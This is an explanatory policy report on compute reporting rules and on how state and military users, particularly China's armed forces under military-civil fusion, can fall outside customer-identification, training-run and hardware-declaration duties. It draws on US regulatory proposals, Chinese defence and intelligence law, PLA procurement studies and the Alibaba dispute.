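# State and military customers in compute reporting rules, and China's military-civil fusion

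## What compute reporting rules are and how a state can fall outside them

A compute reporting rule requires anyone who runs large numbers of AI chips to tell a government who uses them, which large models those users train, or how much hardware there is and where it is. Compute means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Such rules suit private companies fairly well but suit ministries, armies and state laboratories much less well. A rule that China and Western states could share would have to deal with those users too.

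### Why compute is a point of oversight

Egan and Heim (2023) gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, so most developers could not build enough of their own and rented it instead. Because a provider charges by the hour, it already has the figures a government would want, without looking at the customer's data or code. It can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has been exported.

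Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of any threshold. They also conceded that some specialised models that raise biochemical-weapon concerns need little compute. A newer problem is that a count of training operations misses any ability a model gains by computing longer during inference, when it produces answers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud providers could watch for heavy inference instead, but finds it uncertain whether misuse would stand out from ordinary traffic.

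### Providers, resellers, customers and owners

A compute provider lets others use its hardware, usually over the internet. The legal term for the basic service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, IaaS in the US cloud proposal of January 2024 covers processing, storage, networks and similar resources on which customers can run software they choose.

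A reseller buys computing capacity from a provider and sells it on, so the provider may not know who the end users are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, raised this concern in its cloud proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal notes that foreign resellers might not track who their users are, and it would have made American providers responsible for their resellers' identity checks.

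A customer is anyone who rents computing power. A state customer is a government body, armed force, security service or state-controlled organisation that rents it. A self-supplying owner is an organisation that buys chips and trains on them itself, so there is no rental contract or invoice, and no outsider who could report anything. Large technology companies do this for part of their training, and a state can too.

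### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Rules and commentaries often run together three obligations that fall on different parties and tell a government different things.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers it | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | The provider or reseller | A new account, or use above a threshold | Who the customer is, who controls it, what it says the compute is for |
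| Reporting training runs | The developer, or the provider that hosts the run | A run above a set number of operations | That the run exists, and often how the developer secures and tests the model |
| Declaring hardware | The owner | A cluster above a set speed | Where the cluster is and how powerful it is |

For the first duty, Egan and Heim based a list of customer details on banking practice. It covers the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and senior managers, and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registries and record a general statement of purpose. The written procedure is called a customer identification programme. The list suits companies, but a ministry has no certificate of incorporation or shareholders, and the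 list omits the facts that would matter about it (which command or department it answers to, and for whom it is training the model).

A September proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included the other two duties. It would have required a quarterly notice from anyone within its scope who trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, planned to do so within six months, or acquired a cluster with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The agency would then have sent questions, to be answered within 30 days, about the training, physical and digital security, who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the results of safety tests.

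The January 2024 proposal instead combined customer identification with a report that the provider would have to file whenever a foreign customer trained a sufficiently large model. A drafter who exempts state bodies from "the reporting requirement" should therefore specify which requirement, because an army that need not identify itself to a cloud company might still have to declare the cluster it owns, or vice versa.

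### How to measure a training run

The size of a run is a total of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a provider would apply to each customer:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

If 20,000 chips can each do at most $10^{15}$ operations per second and achieve 40% of that in practice, together they perform $20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 8 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. At that rate, they need $1.25 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, or about 145 days, to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

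The provider knows three of the four terms from its own invoices and equipment lists. The share of peak is less certain because it depends on how well the customer's software keeps the chips busy. If the provider assumes full speed, the same customer reaches the reporting threshold on the 58th day instead of the 145th, so a rule should set the figure or specify how to estimate it. The provider can also overcount by including the experiments developers run before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute is two to four times what the final training run uses.

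The American thresholds also apply separately to runs and to hardware, so an owner could complete a reportable run on a cluster that it would not have to declare. At the assumed speed, 20,000 chips have a peak of $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, a fifth of the level at which the September 2024 proposal would have required a declaration. Reaching that level would take 100,000 such chips.

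### The 2023 proposal and what came of it

Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other researchers with proposing customer checks for compute before they did. To counter hackers, an executive order of January 2021 had also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. Egan and Heim's 2023 paper added a design aimed at AI. Only customers above a high threshold, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4, would face the full check. Providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it unchecked. They would also report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile.

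Egan and Heim also used banking to identify how reporting rules are likely to fail. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some clients split their deposits to stay below the threshold, and a developer could split a training project among several providers in the same way. Providers could catch this by sharing information, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. The other lesson was about enforcement, because banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. It is hard to see what penalty would have the same effect on a defence ministry that failed to report.

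The US government took up the idea within months, in its two 2024 proposals, and met resistance. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, shared the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) found deficiencies that would make the cloud proposal ineffective. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites ITIF for the view that customer checks clash with privacy regimes. The September proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The cloud proposal had still not been enacted in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

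Customer checks have since been introduced separately, as conditions on chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain chip export licences to show that the recipient screens its remote users. Applicants must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent (the organisation at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters in one of them.

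The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes further by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a significant volume of compute to entities with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), an export-control measure equal to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is equivalent to 750 of the chips assumed above working with 16-bit numbers, which would take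 more than ten years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations.

The checks proposed in 2023 now exist in part, but at a far lower threshold than their designers intended and for a different purpose, which is to control who may have compute. They do not give any government a general register of large training runs, and a Chinese ministry has no reason to accept them as a model for a shared rule.

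### Three ways out for a state

A state user can escape a compute reporting rule in three ways, and each calls for a different repair. The cases here are invented.

The most obvious way for a state to fall outside a reporting rule is an express exemption. Suppose a rule requires every provider to identify its large customers "except bodies responsible for national defence". A navy rents 20,000 chips from a commercial cloud company for five months and trains a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. The company knows who the customer is and has the invoices, but it lawfully reports nothing to the regulator. The exemption is at least written into the rule, so other governments can read it and negotiate over it.

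A rule's definitions can leave out state bodies even if nobody intended to exempt them. Suppose a country exempts nobody, but its rule applies to "companies that offer compute for payment". A provincial government runs a computing centre that gives free chip time to public laboratories, one of which works for the air force. The centre is not a company and takes no payment, so it does not have to report. Gaps like this are hard to spot because a reader has to check what each defined term leaves out. For instance, the September 2024 proposal applied to a "covered U.S. person", which included entities "organized under the laws of the United States". The definition does not mention government departments.

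Self-supply is the hardest of the three gaps to close. An army research institute buys the same 20,000 chips, installs them on its own base and trains the same model. A duty to identify customers achieves nothing here, since provider and customer are one body. A duty to report training runs works only if it applies to whoever does the training, including the army. A duty to declare hardware, set at $10^{20}$ operations per second, would not cover a cluster of this size. Better record-keeping by cloud providers would not help either, because their records do not cover computing on an organisation's own premises, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names as the main limit of such records. Egan and Heim noted the gap in 2023, but left in-house compute for further study and thought that covering it would probably need new legal authority.

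A state that loses one of these three ways out can turn to another. For example, a navy that loses its exemption can move the work to a state computing centre that the definitions do not cover, and if a later amendment covers the centre, the navy can buy its own chips. A shared rule that covers only commercial providers would therefore give a fair picture of private training but miss state-run training wherever a government had the money and the chips to do it in-house.

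### Where military-civil fusion comes in

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure so that the two sectors support each other. A university laboratory, a cloud company or a city's computing centre may therefore do civilian work and also serve the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

An exemption for military users is only as narrow as its definition of a military user. In the earlier example, the chips could be rented by a university laboratory instead of the navy, with one of the laboratory's forty research contracts being for the navy. If one contract is enough to make the laboratory military, the exemption could cover much of Chinese AI research. If only units in the chain of command count, the exemption stays small, but the navy's model may then be reported under the university's name, which is the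 disclosure the exemption was meant to prevent. Western states also have defence contractors and university laboratories with military funding, but a policy of deliberately mixing military and civilian work makes the problem much larger.

Borrowing a definition from export control will not settle who counts as a military customer, because the two kinds of rule create opposite incentives. A military end user can lose access to chips under US export law, so a borderline organisation has reason to look civilian, whereas under a reporting rule with a military exemption it gains by looking military. The provider has to decide which customers are military, with little evidence beyond registration papers and a statement of purpose that, as Egan and Heim admit, is difficult to verify.

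## How military-civil fusion mixes civilian and military users of compute

Chinese leaders have tried since the late 1970s to tie the country's arms industry to the rest of its economy. At first they wanted arms factories to help civilian industry. The present policy mostly draws civilian technology into the armed forces.

### From Deng's policy to Xi's

Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合) in 1978. It encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, which would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion (军民融合) in 2007. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) says the newer policy aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and money, and to make the defence sector more competitive by letting civilian organisations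 bid for its contracts.

Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Communist Party created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, chaired by Xi, to direct it. Several bodies below the commission share the work. The Central Military Commission commands the PLA, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates the technology industry and oversees seven universities with close military ties, the "Seven Sons of National Defence". A separate National Defence Mobilisation Commission prepares the economy for war. A cloud company that does no military work can therefore still answer to a ministry that promotes fusion, which became the central point in Alibaba's dispute with the Pentagon.

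McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for unclear reasons, while its goals for the defence sector stay the same. Official texts prefer the longer phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), which Article 4 of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, as revised in August 2026, now commits the state to strengthening. The law's general provisions do not mention military-civil fusion, though Article 3 keeps an older slogan about lodging military strength in the civilian population (寓军于民). If a reporting rule defined military users by their part in "military-civil fusion", Chinese officials could truthfully say that those provisions do not contain the term.

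### What the law lets the state demand

Western arguments about Chinese cloud companies often start from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require help from "any relevant department, organization or citizen", according to the summary by Du and Yu (2020). Article 17 lets intelligence officers take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, or requisition them. The officers must return what they take, pay for its use and compensate for any loss.

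These powers are for intelligence work, which the law assigns to state security, police and military intelligence bodies. A military intelligence unit could invoke them to get time on a commercial cloud, but a naval weapons laboratory would have a much weaker case. Article 17 does not list computers, so an agency that wanted chips would more likely rely on the "necessary support" in Article 14. The duty of secrecy may matter more for a reporting rule than the duty to help, because a provider that hosted intelligence work would probably break Article 7 if it named the customer to a regulator.

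The National Defence Mobilisation Law reaches much further into the economy, but mainly in a crisis. The legislature's standing committee revised it on 28 August 2026, and the new text took effect on 1 October. Article 2 defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests" are threatened (official text in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026)). The revision added "development interests", which the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026) takes to cover overseas interests, economic development and technology supply chains.

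Under Article 13, mobilisation normally needs a decision by the standing committee and then an order from the president. But if a direct threat requires an immediate response, Article 14 allows the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission to take the necessary mobilisation measures at once and report to the standing committee at the same time. Article 10 requires organisations and citizens to complete lawful preparations in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state decides to mobilise.

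The state's strongest power over equipment is to take it. Governments at county level and above may expropriate or requisition civilian resources when reserves cannot meet the need in time, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*, an analysis by an Indian think tank. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), by a company that sells research on Chinese firms, lists facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises among the things that governments can take. A data centre includes facilities, equipment and premises. The 2010 law allowed only requisition, which is temporary use, but the 2026 revision adds expropriation, which transfers ownership. China's separate National Defence Law entitles owners to fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses, according to the official English version, China Daily's *Law of the People's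 Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

Article 60, as Datenna summarises it, requires organisations in telecommunications, cybersecurity and a dozen or so other fields to take on defence support tasks and train for them in peacetime. Article 26 makes surveys of resources that could be mobilised part of the government's regular statistics. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), a professor at the PLA's National Defence University points to a new legal duty on surveyed organisations to supply their data. Article 26 leaves the list of surveyed items to a separate scheme, so it does not settle whether the surveys count AI chips. If they do, China already has a domestic version of the hardware declaration that a shared rule would need, with its own statistical offices collecting the figures.

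Article 7 of the revised law requires the state to set up a data service for mobilisation, to collect and use "in accordance with the law" data closely related to mobilisation, and to keep that data secure. It does not give the PLA a standing right to read a cloud company's customer files. Datenna also concludes that the article removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies' data and the military, which goes further than the text.

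These laws determine what the state could do with a data centre, but they are poor evidence of who is using it today. They also create a timing problem for a reporting rule, because a provider's accurate customer list could become useless within a week if a mobilisation order put the whole site at the army's disposal.

### What PLA purchasing records show

The best public evidence of peacetime dealings is the PLA's purchasing notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models to extract the winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. "AI-related" is a broad category here that includes drones, translation software, simulators, robots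 and logistics systems.

In those notices, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The team credited subsidiaries' contracts to any parent named on the subsidiary's website, then studied the 338 organisations that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were less than 15 years old. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms won, while universities and research institutes won 423.

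Nontraditional vendors had entered the market, but mostly for small jobs. State-owned firms received contracts worth $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties, led by the electronics conglomerate CETC.

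Nontraditional vendors may also have ties to the state. The most successful one, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its stake to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, was founded by a former state aircraft designer and had two provincial-level governments as investors. The study counts both as nontraditional because it relied on companies' own reports, and its authors expect that many other nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

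Universities are harder for a compute provider to screen. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven. The best-known public list, compiled by an Australian think tank, already rated 29 of the 51 universities with repeat contracts as high or very high risk for their defence links, but it rated 14 as medium or low and omitted eight. A provider that screened customers against this list would have accepted East China Normal University, which was rated low risk but won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

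The data lack classified contracts and some notices from the first four months of 2023, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. Most of the 1,560 winners won only once, so the study did not classify them. McFaul and colleagues do not treat the sample as representative of PLA buying. They also cannot tell whether fusion policy caused the pattern or whether China's technology industry grew and began selling to everyone, including the PLA.

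*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines an earlier stage of procurement, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. These invitations to bid show what PLA units wanted but not whether anyone delivered it. The researchers translated them all with a language model, then read a large subset by hand, choosing those about command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Many were surprisingly explicit about sensitive uses, probably because the PLA hoped to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings because the documents are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually.

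### How much compute the notices imply

None of this measures compute directly, but the contract prices limit how much compute these contracts could have bought. The training run described in the previous section uses 20,000 chips for 145 days, or 69.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The average contract won by a nontraditional vendor, about $170,000, would pay for those 20,000 chips for a little over four hours. All the priced contracts in the CSET data total $535.5 million, enough for fewer than four such runs if the PLA had bought nothing else.

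The requests that do mention hardware are small too. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16 of them running at 40% of peak would take almost 500 years to do $10^{26}$ operations.

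A PLA unit's request of July 2024 is closer to what a compute provider would encounter. The unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core is normally a small part of a processor. Suppose, generously, that each core-hour meant an hour on an entire A100, whose peak is $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second:

$$10^{7} \times 3600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

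That is less than a twentieth of the American reporting threshold. Public notices show varied military uses, but a rule covering only very large training runs would miss nearly all of them. If the PLA has paid for a run above the threshold, it has probably done so through classified contracts, which these studies exclude by design. McFaul and Bresnick caution that their documents cannot show the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

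### What buying a model shows about compute

PLA units also buy systems built on models that civilian companies trained. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a private AI company, a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which has clearance for classified projects and builds its computing hardware mainly on Huawei processors. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, for tasks ranging from translation and flight-path analysis to controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

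Three different organisations may use compute for a military AI system. The developer trains the model, perhaps long before any military buyer appears. A contractor may then adapt it with further training on military documents, which usually takes far less compute. Finally, the PLA or its contractor runs the finished system. A procurement notice for a DeepSeek-based translation tool shows that the PLA intends to run the tool and that a contractor may adapt it. The notice does not show that DeepSeek's training cluster was a military facility, or that anyone in the military used, paid for or influenced the original training.

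The developer need not even know about the sale. Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), and by March 2026 other people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone can download these models and install them on a closed network. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use Qwen-32B and a model it called "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek made its best-known model of that size by further training Llama, a model released by the American company Meta. If the laboratory meant that one, most of the training compute behind its tool came from Meta.

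McFaul and Bresnick draw a different conclusion from the same purchases. They argue that China's commercial laboratories, not its government, build the country's best models, so limiting those laboratories' access to chips would also slow the PLA. Their argument is about who benefits from compute, and it can hold even if no laboratory has ever had a military customer. A reporting rule, however, has to record who used the compute and for whom. If benefit to the PLA were the test, every developer of a good open model, including American developers, would count as a military user.

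Other evidence would reveal more about the training itself. The run would be at least partly military if a PLA unit had signed a contract with the developer before training began, supplied its own data, paid for the chips or received weights that the developer never published. If the PLA uses a model through the developer's own cloud service, the developer's chips also do military work each time the model answers a PLA query. Procurement notices seldom settle these points, but a provider or developer could be asked about each of them.

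Some PLA researchers have doubts about the models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's large R1 model too big for small autonomous platforms, and have found that the more compact V3 sometimes suggests overly aggressive targets. Other analysts worry that open-source components could expose code or leak data. The PLA could respond to such doubts by training its own models, in which case the reportable compute would be military from the start.

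### Who owns the computing centres

Chinese AI compute has several kinds of owner, and military work reaches each by a different route.

| Owner | Examples | How military work can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Private cloud companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance | A PLA unit rents capacity, or a contractor or university rents it and uses it for a PLA contract |
| State telecom operators | China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | The same rentals, plus the defence support duties of telecom firms |
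| Local-government centres | City "intelligent computing centres", such as Wuhan's | Local firms and universities with PLA contracts receive cheap or free time |
| National supercomputing centres | Tianjin, Guangzhou, Wuxi | Weapons researchers get time as scientific users, or a unit buys core-hours |
| State laboratories and academies | Peng Cheng Laboratory, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | The laboratory wins a PLA contract and does the work on its own machines |

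The PLA also has its own chips. Most of the hardware requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for equipment to install on the buyer's premises.

Military use of a commercial cloud is easier to identify when a PLA unit rents chips directly than when a contractor does, because the provider at least has the name of the unit or its purchasing agent. Suppose a small software company with one PLA contract and thirty civilian ones rents 500 chips. Its ownership records look civilian, and its account shows total chip-hours but not how many went to each customer's work. Only the company could know how much of its computing served the PLA, and even it might have trouble working that out if the same model went into both a factory inspection system and a military drone.

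It can also be unclear who counts as the provider at a city computing centre. A municipal investment company may own the building, a manufacturer such as Huawei may supply and maintain the hardware, and a third company may sell the computing time. If a rule requires "the provider" to report without defining the term, each company can claim that another is responsible. Since 2022 the central government has also been linking data centres across regions through a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which makes it easier for a customer in one province to run work in another.

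The supercomputing centres have the oldest military connections. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, designed the Tianhe machines at Tianjin and Guangzhou. Those machines also serve weather forecasters, oil companies and university scientists. The US government has placed several centres under export restrictions, including the one at Jinan. At the state laboratories, the owner may itself be the military contractor. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 AI-related contracts worth $19.8 million in the CSET data.

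### The dispute over how far fusion reaches

The US government has generally described fusion as a directed system. A 2020 State Department fact sheet presented it as a strategy, personally overseen by Xi, to remove the barriers between China's civilian research and commercial sectors and its defence sector, so that the PLA could become the world's most advanced military. On that account, private ownership offers little reassurance, because the PLA will eventually get any useful technology. The Jamestown Foundation similarly calls the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "only ever a matter of time".

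Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai challenged this picture in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that American officials often treated fusion as something China had already achieved when it was still a goal. In their view, Beijing has to promote fusion so hard because China's military and civilian sectors have been poorly connected. Entrenched state-owned firms, licensing requirements and secrecy rules hindered private companies that wanted defence work, and many companies had little interest in it. They also noted that Chinese planners had studied the American defence industry's ties to universities and start-ups and hoped to copy them.

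The later procurement data support part of each account. Hundreds of private companies now win PLA contracts, where such firms once faced often insurmountable barriers. They won about 61% of the recorded contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned firms. (The notices list only the three most competitive bids, so the true rates are lower.) But the same study found that high barriers remain, particularly for major weapons, and that the biggest contracts still go to the old conglomerates. Its 1,560 winners are also a tiny share of China's technology firms. The two statutes offer more support than the purchasing records for the stronger American claim that the state can obtain help from any company when it insists. The records mostly show the PLA advertising for bids and paying suppliers.

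The Alibaba case shows that neither side's evidence settles what a particular cloud company has done. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House national security memo claiming that Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets. *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (AFP, 2025) reports that the memo alleged the company passes customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, to the Chinese authorities and the PLA. *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (Firstpost, 2025) reports that the memo also alleged Alibaba provides AI-related services to the PLA. The memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence but gave no details of the supposed targets, and the *Financial Times* said it could not independently verify the claims.

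Alibaba told AFP that the report was "completely false". It also questioned the leaker's motives and called the leak a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. The published allegations also describe different kinds of conduct. Handing over payment records, though serious for Alibaba's customers, would not make the PLA a user of Alibaba's compute, but providing AI services might, depending on whose chips ran them.

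The Pentagon reached a similar conclusion on separate grounds in June 2026, when it added Alibaba to its list of companies that it says aid China's military. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said Alibaba was affiliated with the commission that manages China's state assets, and that it contributed to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denied any relationship with the commission. It said that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, and wrote in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate". Its spokesperson told the state-run Global Times (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026) that the company is not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy".

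The courts have not yet decided who is right about Alibaba. In October 2026 a judge temporarily blocked a related restriction on Pentagon contractors whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba, but the company remains on the list (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). That August, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI, finding merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support its listing. This is a concern for any shared rule that would settle military status with evidence only one government can see, because the other government would have to accept the finding too.

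### American firms and what differs in law

American cloud companies also serve both military and civilian customers. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each for AI work. A rule that counted every firm with a defence contract as military would include all of these companies. The amounts are far larger than any in the public PLA notices, but the difference reflects Chinese secrecy as much as Chinese spending.

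The US government, like China's, can compel technology companies to work for it as well as pay them to. The Defense Production Act lets it require firms to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other business, and surveillance law lets it direct communications providers to assist secretly with foreign intelligence collection.

American and Chinese law differ in how broad the duty is and what a company can do about it. American powers apply to particular kinds of orders and providers, whereas Article 7 of China's intelligence law places a general duty on every organisation and citizen. An American company can also take the government to court. Yahoo challenged a secret surveillance order in 2007 and lost the following year, but judges outside the executive heard its arguments. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from accepting suits over acts of state in defence and foreign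 affairs, and the Communist Party leads the courts as well as the army. A Chinese cloud company that objected to a military demand could negotiate, delay or appeal to a friendly official, but it could not expect an independent judge to excuse it from complying.

Western governments will therefore tend to trust a Chinese provider's assurance that it has no military customers less than the same assurance from an American provider. Chinese negotiators can answer that a definition based on legal compulsion, if applied evenly, would also cover every American company that can receive a priority defence order.

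## Deciding whether a Chinese compute user counts as military

Under American law, whether an organisation counts as military depends on whether an official list names it, whether its work supports military uses, and where it or its owner has its headquarters. The state's power to force a company to help is not enough by itself. Congress and the Commerce Department wrote these tests to control who may buy American technology and who may sell to the Pentagon. A cloud provider screening a Chinese customer would start with the lists, since a name search takes seconds, then look at the customer's work and trace its owners.

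### Named lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations and people who generally cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments adds a name when specific facts suggest that the party has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. That standard covers much more than military work, so the list includes police bureaus in Xinjiang, for their part in repressing Uyghurs, as well as weapons laboratories. A provider therefore cannot conclude that a customer serves the PLA just because it is on the list.

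For years, a listing also did little to stop an organisation from renting compute. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An organisation that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore often rent time on the same chip in another country.

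The Pentagon keeps a separate list under section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. It names "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if the PLA, or another body under the Central Military Commission, owns or controls it or uses it as an agent. Congress later widened this part to include affiliation with other state bodies, among them the commission that manages state assets, which is why that commission came up in Alibaba's dispute with the Pentagon. A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor", a term that covers:

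- organisations that knowingly receive state or Party assistance through science and technology programmes begun under China's military industrial planning
- organisations affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including through research partnerships and projects
- organisations that receive assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from the agency that supervises China's arms industry
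- any organisation that the State Council defines as a defence enterprise
- organisations in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, affiliated with one, or receiving state assistance through one
- holders of military production licences
- organisations that advertise on military procurement platforms
- any others that the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate.

Several of these criteria can apply to a company that has never sold anything to the PLA. A software start-up could qualify because it rents an office in an industrial park that the criteria cover. The definition is also too narrow for compute reporting. A Chinese military company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. The PLA's combat units and the Ministry of National Defence do none of these as a business, so the list excludes them. It also excludes any AI laboratory with no American business.

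A provider can easily check whether the Pentagon has listed a customer, but it could not apply the eight criteria itself, because it would need to know about research partnerships, licences and state guidance that may not be public. A listing does not stop the provider from serving the customer, since the main legal consequence is that the Pentagon may not contract with the company.

Both lists lag behind events. In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that US officials suspected of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). A provider that relied on the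 Entity List would have found nothing wrong for more than a year after the first reports.

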